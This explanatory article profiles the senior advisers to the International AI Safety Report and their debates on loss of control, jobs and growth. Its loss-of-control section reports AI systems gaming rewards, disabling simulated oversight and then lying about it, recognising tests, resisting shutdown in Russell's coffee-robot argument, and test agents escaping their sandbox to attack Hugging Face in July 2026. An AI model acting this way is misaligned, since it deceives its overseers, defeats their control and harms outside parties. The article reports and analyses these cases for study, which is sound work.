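# The senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report

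## Who the senior advisers are and what they do

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how people might reduce it. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. About 30 researchers draft the text under Bengio and the lead writers. Two groups advise the writers. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel). Bengio appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on drafts.

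Thirty-four people have served as senior advisers since 2024. Most are computer scientists at universities, but the group also includes two economists, a sociologist, a political scientist and a former member of the European Parliament. The advisers publicly disagree with one another on some of the Report's main subjects.

### Where the Report came from

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations, including the United States and China, agreed to build a shared body of evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio explained that the model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate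 science for governments. A Secretariat in the UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, handles the administration with staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded.

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul and had 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and had 96. Bengio said the Key Updates, shorter reports between full editions, were introduced because a yearly report was already too slow for the field. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, *Second Key Update* by Bengio,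 Clare and colleagues (2025), came out in November and covered safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, with a narrower scope than the first.

All of these cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition includes a chatbot that writes computer code, summarises contracts and answers chemistry questions, but not a program that only plays chess.

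No third edition appears to have been announced as of early December 2026. In February 2025 the UK Government committed to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home", and British staff still ran it for the 2026 edition. Bengio has since become co-chair of a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, and its next report will feed into a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. The panel has its own members and mandate, and the Report's senior advisers have no role in it as advisers.

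### The rules of February 2024

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (1 February 2024) sets out who does what. Bengio, the Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the Report (paragraph 16) and makes the final decisions on its scope, its writers and its content, down to the wording (paragraph 17). He appoints the writers (paragraph 18) and "a group of senior expert advisers to provide direction, advice, and support" to them (paragraph 19). Both writers and advisers are publicly named and share credit as contributors (paragraph 20).

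The document contains nothing else about senior advisers. It does not set their number or term of office, and it does not provide for them to meet or vote.

The procedure for the Panel is much fuller. Each nation present at Bletchley nominates a representative, as does the United Nations (paragraph 23). The EU has had a seat from the start, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also does policy research, had one by the 2025 edition. The Panel meets at least twice while a Report is being prepared, with Bengio presiding (paragraph 24), and the Secretariat collates its comments (paragraph 28). Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus (paragraph 31). If they fail, Bengio decides (paragraph 32). The members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix (paragraph 33).

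Senior advisers have no equivalent of paragraph 33. An adviser who thinks a chapter is wrong can argue with the writers and with Bengio, or publish a rebuttal elsewhere, but has no way under the rules to record the objection in the Report.

The interim edition shows the difference in practice. It has a page at the back headed "Differing views", and both entries come from one Panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. In the first, as Bengio recorded it, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He argued that readers could conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover the range of regulatory responses.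 He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risk before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

Both entries are about tone and coverage, and neither disputes a finding. A senior adviser might well have had opinions on tone and coverage too, but readers can't tell from the published text whether any of the 26 advisers of 2024 shared Seoighe's complaint or had the opposite one. The tables of contents of the two full editions list no section of differing views. Bengio may have settled every dispute on the Panel, or it may be that nobody took up the offer of an appendix.

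Under paragraph 5 of the rules, the process should include experts "across a breadth of views", and Bengio must pick the advisers in line with that principle. Disagreement among them is therefore part of the design. Bengio's website post describes the first 26 as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds", which suggests that he took the principle seriously. Reports should set out where experts disagree and why (paragraph 8), so an adviser may get a scientific disagreement into the text. Reports should also stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations (paragraph 11), which rules out endorsing a law that an adviser prefers.

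It is unclear whether these rules still apply. Paragraph 15 limits everything from the Chair's powers onwards to the first two iterations of the first report, the interim edition and the full edition of January 2025. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further report. The rules appear in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, whose change log shows only one revision, an updated list of Panel members on 4 July 2025. This suggests that nobody has published new rules and that the 2026 edition came out under a text that had expired on its own terms. In practice the arrangements look much the same, with a Chair who has ultimate responsibility, a nominated Panel, and a group of senior advisers.

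### How drafts reach them

A much wider range of people has read drafts since 2024. Bengio wrote in a closing note to the interim edition that input came only from the writing group, the senior advisers and outside experts on particular sections, including a very few civil society organisations, though the Panel also commented. He had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but governments could nominate anyone to the Panel, and Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. In the same note, Bengio invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition, and both reviewed that edition.

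Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review for the 2026 edition. First, outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they knew about. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Eighteen companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with about 30 civil society organisations. The writers and the Chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

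Bengio and colleagues describe the senior advisers as one of several groups of reviewers, involved at the same stage as the companies whose products the Report assesses. This is a smaller role than the "direction" in the 2024 rules. But the description is brief and may leave out earlier contact between advisers and writers. Bengio and colleagues also don't explain how much weight an adviser's comment carries compared with a company's.

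Separately from the senior advisers, the 2026 edition names two "Advisers to the Chair", Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann. Privitera was the lead writer of the first edition and Mindermann was its scientific lead. They helped plan the second edition between February and July 2025 and then became consultants to the team.

### Who has served

The interim edition lists 26 senior advisers, the 2025 edition 32 and the 2026 edition 24. Sixteen people are on all three lists. The table groups the advisers by the editions in which they appear and shows each person's most recent listed affiliation.

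| Editions | Number | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 16 | Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), Nick Jennings (Loughborough), Teresa Ludermir (Federal University of Pernambuco), Vidushi Marda (AI Collaborative), Helen Margetts (Oxford), John McDermid (York), Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Gopal Ramchurn (Responsible AI UK), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Marietje Schaake (Stanford), Alvaro Soto (Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile), Lee Tiedrich (Duke), Gaël Varoquaux (Inria), Andrew Yao (Tsinghua), Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua) |
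| 2024 and 2025 | 9 | Olubayo Adekanmbi (EqualyzAI), David Dalrymple (ARIA), Edward Felten (Princeton), Pascale Fung (Meta), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas (IMF), Andreas Krause (ETH Zurich), Percy Liang (Stanford), Alice Oh (KAIST), Dawn Song (Berkeley) |
| 2025 and 2026 | 7 | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Jane Munga (Carnegie Endowment), Clara Neppel (IEEE), Bernhard Schölkopf (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) |
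| 2024 only | 1 | Paul Christiano (US AI Safety Institute) |
| 2026 only | 1 | Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) |

The two best-known newcomers, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, joined for the 2025 edition. Most of the turnover came afterwards. Nine of the 32 advisers listed in January 2025, including the prominent American computer scientists Percy Liang and Dawn Song, are missing from the February 2026 list. They were already missing from the First Key Update in October 2025, which lists 23 senior advisers, all of whom reappear in 2026. Conitzer, a computer scientist, joined between the Second Key Update and the 2026 edition.

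The editions give no reason for most of the departures, but they carry notes on three people who took up other posts. In the interim edition, Bengio noted that Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, contributed before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and that Pascale Fung, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, contributed before joining Meta. The 2025 edition repeats the note on Fung and adds one on Olubayo Adekanmbi, formerly of Data Science Nigeria, who had moved to EqualyzAI, an AI start-up. The notes do not explain why the new posts mattered. A likely reason is paragraph 7 of the rules, under which reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. In Fung's case, the ban on company input to the interim edition is another likely reason.

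These notes also affect the totals. Fung had left for Meta by May 2024 but is still among the 32 listed in January 2025, while Christiano, who had a similar note in 2024, was no longer listed by then. A name in the 2025 edition is therefore evidence that someone contributed at some point, but they may have stopped advising before it came out.

Some of the advisers work outside universities. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas came from the research department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy. Clara Neppel works for the IEEE, a professional association for engineers that also writes technical standards. David Dalrymple was at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, and Jane Munga is at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. Bengio appoints senior advisers as individuals, and none of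 these organisations had a seat to fill. Gourinchas's presence in 2024 and 2025 therefore did not commit the IMF to anything, and his absence in 2026 does not indicate that the IMF withdrew.

### The United States and the 2026 edition

By contrast, governments choose who sits on the Panel. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' member for the interim edition and again in January 2025. As late as July 2025, the UK Government's notice of Panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, named another Commerce official, the lawyer Abby Warren. The 2026 edition lists no American on the Panel. Its members were nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A year earlier, 30 nations had nominated members.

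Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It has not publicly explained why, but the decision fits a wider change of policy. A few weeks after the 2025 edition appeared, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", as Ali reported in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

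Six advisers at American universities stayed on from the 2025 list: Acemoglu, Dietterich, Narayanan, Russell, Schaake and Tiedrich. Conitzer joined them in 2026, making seven of the 24. Their places depend on Bengio, not the Department of Commerce, so the American government could leave the project without the Report losing their expertise. The Report did lose a channel into the administration, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and the rules do not give senior advisers that duty.

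### What being listed does not mean

Every edition carries a disclaimer. Up to and including the First Key Update, it said that the Report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments behind it. The *Second Key Update* and later editions say "does not necessarily represent", which must be more accurate, since Bengio, the Chair, has the final say on every sentence.

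Under paragraph 20, senior advisers therefore share credit for helping with the Report, which does not mean they endorse it. The rules contain no step at which they approve the final text. In the 2025 edition, the contributors wrote collectively that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A sentence in the Report about loss of control cannot be quoted as Hinton's or Narayanan's opinion merely because both are on the list.

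The advisers' comments on drafts do not appear to have been published, so the changes each adviser asked for are unknown outside the project. Advisers' accounts of the work are also hard to find. One adviser, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, commented publicly on the 2026 edition in digitalpolicy.ie's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), but she discussed the speed of AI progress and how little anyone understands its effects on people, not what advising involved. The closest thing to an insider's account comes from one of the report's writers, Sayash Kapoor, who drafted the 2025 edition's section on open models and is Narayanan's co-author on other work. He told Ali that the contributors held "wildly different opinions". He thought even setting out their disagreements was useful, since those were often the areas that needed more research. The evidence for any one adviser's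 views is what that person has written and said elsewhere.

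## Whether people could lose control of AI

Three of the best-known senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have publicly warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. A fourth, Arvind Narayanan, argues that ordinary engineering and institutions can keep it under control. Both sides now have to account for an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company.

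### What the Report means by loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user doesn't qualify, because its operator can still turn it off. The report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than the "passive" kind, in which people hand over decisions to AI and gradually stop checking them.

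Active loss of control can happen only if AI systems can evade control, they tend to use that ability, and people have deployed them where they have the opportunity.

The three main editions define the problem differently and also divide expert opinion differently.

| Edition | Definition | How experts divide | Systems of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe enough to consider | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk |
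| 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Implausible; likely; or a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention | Experts agree that they pose no meaningful risk of active loss of control |
| 2026 | The same, but regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention, given the severity | Early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level needed |

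The middle group's estimate of the risk went from "low" to "modest" between 2024 and 2025. The 2026 edition no longer has a separate category for people who think loss of control is likely, so someone who read only that edition could miss how worried some experts are. But it better explains why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues point to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment. They also give the sceptics' two main arguments, that AI will never become capable enough and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

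None of these summaries gives the number of experts in each group or links a position to a particular adviser. Some advisers may not fit any of the groups. When the interim edition came out, Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* quoted Marietje Schaake, who wanted political leaders to deal with present harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems.

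### Russell's argument

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out his case in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his example, a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. A sufficiently capable robot will work out that it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off, so disabling the switch improves its chances. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying on is useful for getting the coffee. The same holds for almost any other objective, and a more capable robot has more ways to keep itself on.

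This would matter less if the objective were right, but Russell argues that people can't write down everything they care about. The person who wanted coffee also wanted the other customers in the café to be unharmed, but didn't think to mention it. A machine with a fixed objective will therefore sacrifice things its designers left out, and will have reason to resist when they try to correct the mistake. The example is Russell's, though Bengio credits the line "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead" only to "one researcher" when he quotes it in the 2025 edition.

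His remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences instead of pursuing fixed objectives. A machine would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. If a person then reached for the off switch, the machine would have evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell modelled this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let *U* be how much the machine's plan is worth to the person, which the person knows and the machine does not. The machine can go ahead, which is worth the average of *U* over all the values it considers possible. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can wait and leave the switch to the person, who will allow the plan only if *U* is positive. Waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced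 by zero, which is never less than the value of either other option.

Suppose the coffee robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the person would stop the plan if it were bad. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. If there is also a 10% chance that the person presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 9, so the certain robot does better to disable the switch.

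The example also shows a weakness in the remedy. As a machine learns more about people, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. If what it has learned is wrong, it may become confident in that mistake.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current AI. Bengio's 2025 edition describes mathematical results suggesting that, for a sufficiently capable goal-directed system, most ways of generalising from its training would lead it to seek power or undermine control. Some of the key results assume that every way of generalising is equally likely. Bengio calls this assumption wrong, and developers have considerable influence over what a model learns. Researchers also can't directly observe a "goal" inside a language model, and may not be justified in assuming that it has one in Russell's sense.

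There is better evidence that AI systems can pursue objectives their developers didn't intend. In one experiment that Bengio describes, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing and less true, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. In a case closer to disabling an off switch, Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Researchers had told these models to achieve a goal "at all costs", so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted.

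### Hinton, Yao and the joint statements

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. At an *MIT Technology Review* conference that month, he argued that a system able to set its own sub-goals would soon find that gaining more control helps with most other goals. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, up from his earlier estimate of 10%.

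These odds are Hinton's personal judgement and do not come from a model or a data set. In the interim edition, Bengio noted that there was no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was. The figure is also for extinction, which is only one possible result of losing control. Bengio compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

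Hinton is less confident than Russell that people can stay in charge. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother are a rare case in which a less intelligent being influences a more intelligent one.

Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has taken a similar position, most visibly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Russell, Bengio and another adviser, Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yao, Hinton, Russell and Zhang signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. They also ruled out AI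 that helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently misleads its makers about its abilities.

A second statement, from Venice in September 2024, warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity and called on countries to prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, Yao and others pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems and asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which Yao, Hinton and Russell co-wrote with others, is mainly about policy.

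A joint statement is weaker evidence of a person's views than a book, because the signatories must all accept the wording. Even so, these statements are evidence that fear of losing control of AI is not limited to the West or Silicon Valley.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan makes the fullest opposing case of any adviser in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, one of the Report's writers. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that this doesn't require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

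In their first argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power also depends on money, access, tools and permission. Humans became powerful through technology, while their brains hardly changed. A very capable AI system therefore doesn't automatically become powerful, and the people who oversee it can use AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent.

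Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, with large effects on society taking decades, because invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own speed limits. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool based on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Good test results do little to speed this up. AI can pass the bar exam, but "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day," as Narayanan put it in slides for a talk.

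They answer the coffee robot example by pointing to slow adoption. They imagine somebody sending a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible, and the robot breaking traffic laws or stealing the paperclips. Its owners, they argue, would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important, because a system has to behave well in minor jobs before people give it major ones.

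This filter works only if bad behaviour shows up early. Bengio's 2025 edition gives the example of a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, so it learns to stay off only when the owner is home. An AI system that could tell when people were checking it might pass every minor test in the same way. Evidence since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote has weakened their case on this point. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

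However, Narayanan and Kapoor list many means of control besides aligning a model's goals with its developers' intentions, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs and the security rule of giving a program only the access it needs. They are right to distinguish control from alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats alignment as sufficient for the developer to keep control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system. It also records a dispute over whether such measures can ever be strong enough for highly capable systems, which is probably the main source of disagreement between Narayanan and Russell.

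The two sides disagree less about probabilities than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no odds. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, so he also considers survival more likely. Someone could accept both views and still have to decide how much to spend on reducing that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from failures. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

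### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. Rishi Bommasani has also been one of the Report's writers.

Narayanan and Kapoor already called AI transformative in 2025, but they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for them. Kapoor and colleagues have since conceded that capabilities will probably keep improving quickly and that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on, and want to measure it as an early warning.

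They keep the central claim that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still treat alignment as one of several defences, and call resilience the most neglected. They also still reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which they say some of the AI industry's strongest critics share with its chief executives. They don't repeat the forecast of decades or the claim that superintelligence is incoherent in their four theses, but they don't withdraw either.

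On automated research, they point out that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers but less at open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials with better models, so this part of their case could change quickly.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents began communicating with one another through an internal software system, got past the controls that separated them from the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity. OpenAI said the actions were unintended and a by-product of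 the models' attempts to solve the test.

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. The immediate consequences were limited. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control, and Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. However, the incident does not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI detected the behaviour and regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as is known, extremely costly.

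In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that models showed the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms, in laboratory settings, and usually failed or got caught. Within months, the incident made that assessment of their capabilities out of date. Sceptics who expected AI never to become capable enough now have a weaker argument. The incident is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they always assumed that AI would become far more advanced.

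The agents' behaviour fits the first half of Russell's argument, because they pursued their objective by means that its designers had not intended. "It's not gone rogue," the security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Woodward was correcting the headlines, but his remark is consistent with Russell's argument, since Russell's coffee robot doesn't rebel either. The second half of the argument gets less support. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve a test, which is not evidence that they would have resisted being switched off.

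Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the means of control they recommend were partly missing. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, and it maintains that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from how the company designed and managed the test. A commentary in Lawfare made a related complaint that OpenAI's apology also advertised its models' power. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

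But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face. The main model had no customers and had not gradually earned trust, and it did its damage from inside a test. If a model is most dangerous before its release, how quickly law firms or hospitals adopt AI matters much less to the risk.

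## What AI will do to jobs and growth

AI's effect on jobs and growth depends heavily on how quickly people adopt it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks adoption will be slow, as Narayanan does. Acemoglu is also the senior adviser who has estimated the size of the effect.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of what new technology adds to an economy.

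Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem, according to which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the saving times that part's share of the economy. If contract drafting makes up 1% of GDP and AI makes it 14% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.14% more productive. He therefore needed the share of tasks that AI would affect and the average saving on them.

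The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. Tasks that AI could help with or take over make up 20% of GDP, and using AI will be profitable for 23% of those, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. AI saves 27% of a task's labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of total costs, so the task becomes 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

GDP would grow by somewhat more, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so even the higher figure is less than one average year's growth. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, predicted that AI would add 7% to global GDP over ten years, as Walsh noted in *A new look at the economics of AI*.

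The 27% saving still looks reasonable. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that most experiments in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15% to 30%. The 23% figure is less certain because it comes from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), and the economics of a language model that drafts emails or writes code could be quite different.

### A larger share of tasks

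Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel wrote the best-known reply to Acemoglu in 2024. They used the same formula and got a gain of 6.8%, about ten times his. The table shows where the difference comes from by swapping the two sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% | 0.66% |
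| Acemoglu's tasks, Aghion and Bunel's saving | 4.6% | 40% × 57% = 22.8% | 1.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel's tasks, Acemoglu's saving | 60% × 50% = 30% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel's | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from different estimates of the share of tasks AI will affect. Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving per task would give a gain of 4.3% if AI profitably affected 30% of the economy.

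High estimates also depend on how much AI saves on each task. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used a similar formula for three scenarios to 2030, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. Their most cautious scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total in six years. Their most extreme scenario also has AI affecting 30% of tasks, but with a far larger saving on each.

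All these calculations cover only the tasks that AI makes cheaper. If AI also produced new kinds of goods or sped up scientific discovery, the formula would leave out much of the benefit.

### Acemoglu's views in 2026

Acemoglu's views have changed slightly as AI has improved. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration since late 2025 had surprised him and that AI agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

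If AI profitably affected 10% of the economy, his formula would give a gain of 1.4%, which is double his original forecast but still small. The comparison is rough because firms would not always save money by using AI for tasks it can do.

AI could also do workers a lot of harm even if it has only a small effect on productivity. Bengio reported in the 2025 edition that people who lose their jobs involuntarily often earn 5% to 30% less for up to 20 years, even after finding new work.

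Acemoglu sounded more cautious in an essay published the same month, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he expected AI to be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over ten years. He pointed out that the gains from AI had not shown up in productivity statistics, and that electricity took decades to change industry.

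His main example is speech recognition. In 1997 a program called Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised words with 95% accuracy, yet consumers got little from the technology for about twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The example shows that good technology can go unused, but people have taken up general-purpose AI much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Acemoglu's argument now depends less on whether people use AI than on whether firms reorganise work around it.

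### Replacing workers or helping them

Acemoglu thinks the effect on jobs depends on whether companies build AI that replaces workers or AI that makes them more useful, and he argues that they are putting too much effort into the first. A school, for example, could buy software meant to take over from the teacher, or a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle with a topic so that the teacher can help them. He favours AI that helps workers because people and AI are good at different things. People can learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data.

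He gives several reasons why the industry prefers automation. Large technology companies already make their money from software and advertising, and their dominance makes it hard for newcomers to try something else. Many of their leaders are also committed to building superhuman machines and underrate what ordinary workers can do.

He would therefore tax labour and capital equally, so that firms have no tax reason to prefer a machine to an employee. He would also subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising, and create markets in which experts can sell high-quality data.

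Bengio and colleagues warn that it is often hard to predict whether an AI system will displace workers or complement them, because much depends on how employers use it. They also describe research showing that the effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the expert tasks, more people can do the job but it pays less, whereas automating the simple tasks raises pay but reduces the number of people employed. A tool that does research for senior lawyers might therefore help them but be bad for trainees.

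Firms may also have little choice. If full automation becomes cheaper, a company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. That is a reason to use taxes and subsidies, as most of Acemoglu's proposals do, rather than appeals to employers.

### Superintelligence and the open letters

In October 2025, Acemoglu and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Business Today reported in *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025). The ban would last until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely.

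Acemoglu's signature did not mean that he expected superintelligence soon. After the attack on Hugging Face, he argued that the real problem was "distorted intelligence". He suspected that the agents had done what their training rewarded, meeting targets that could not fully capture what people wanted. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, describes Acemoglu's solution as keeping AI within safe domains, and objects that this would restrict experiments to a few people.

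Joshua Gans, also an economist, adds that AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, and that safety researchers have worried about this for years. He is right, since Russell's coffee robot also follows a badly specified objective. Acemoglu and Russell differ mainly on what happens as such systems become more capable. Acemoglu expects them to malfunction and break down more often, while Russell expects them to get better at resisting correction.

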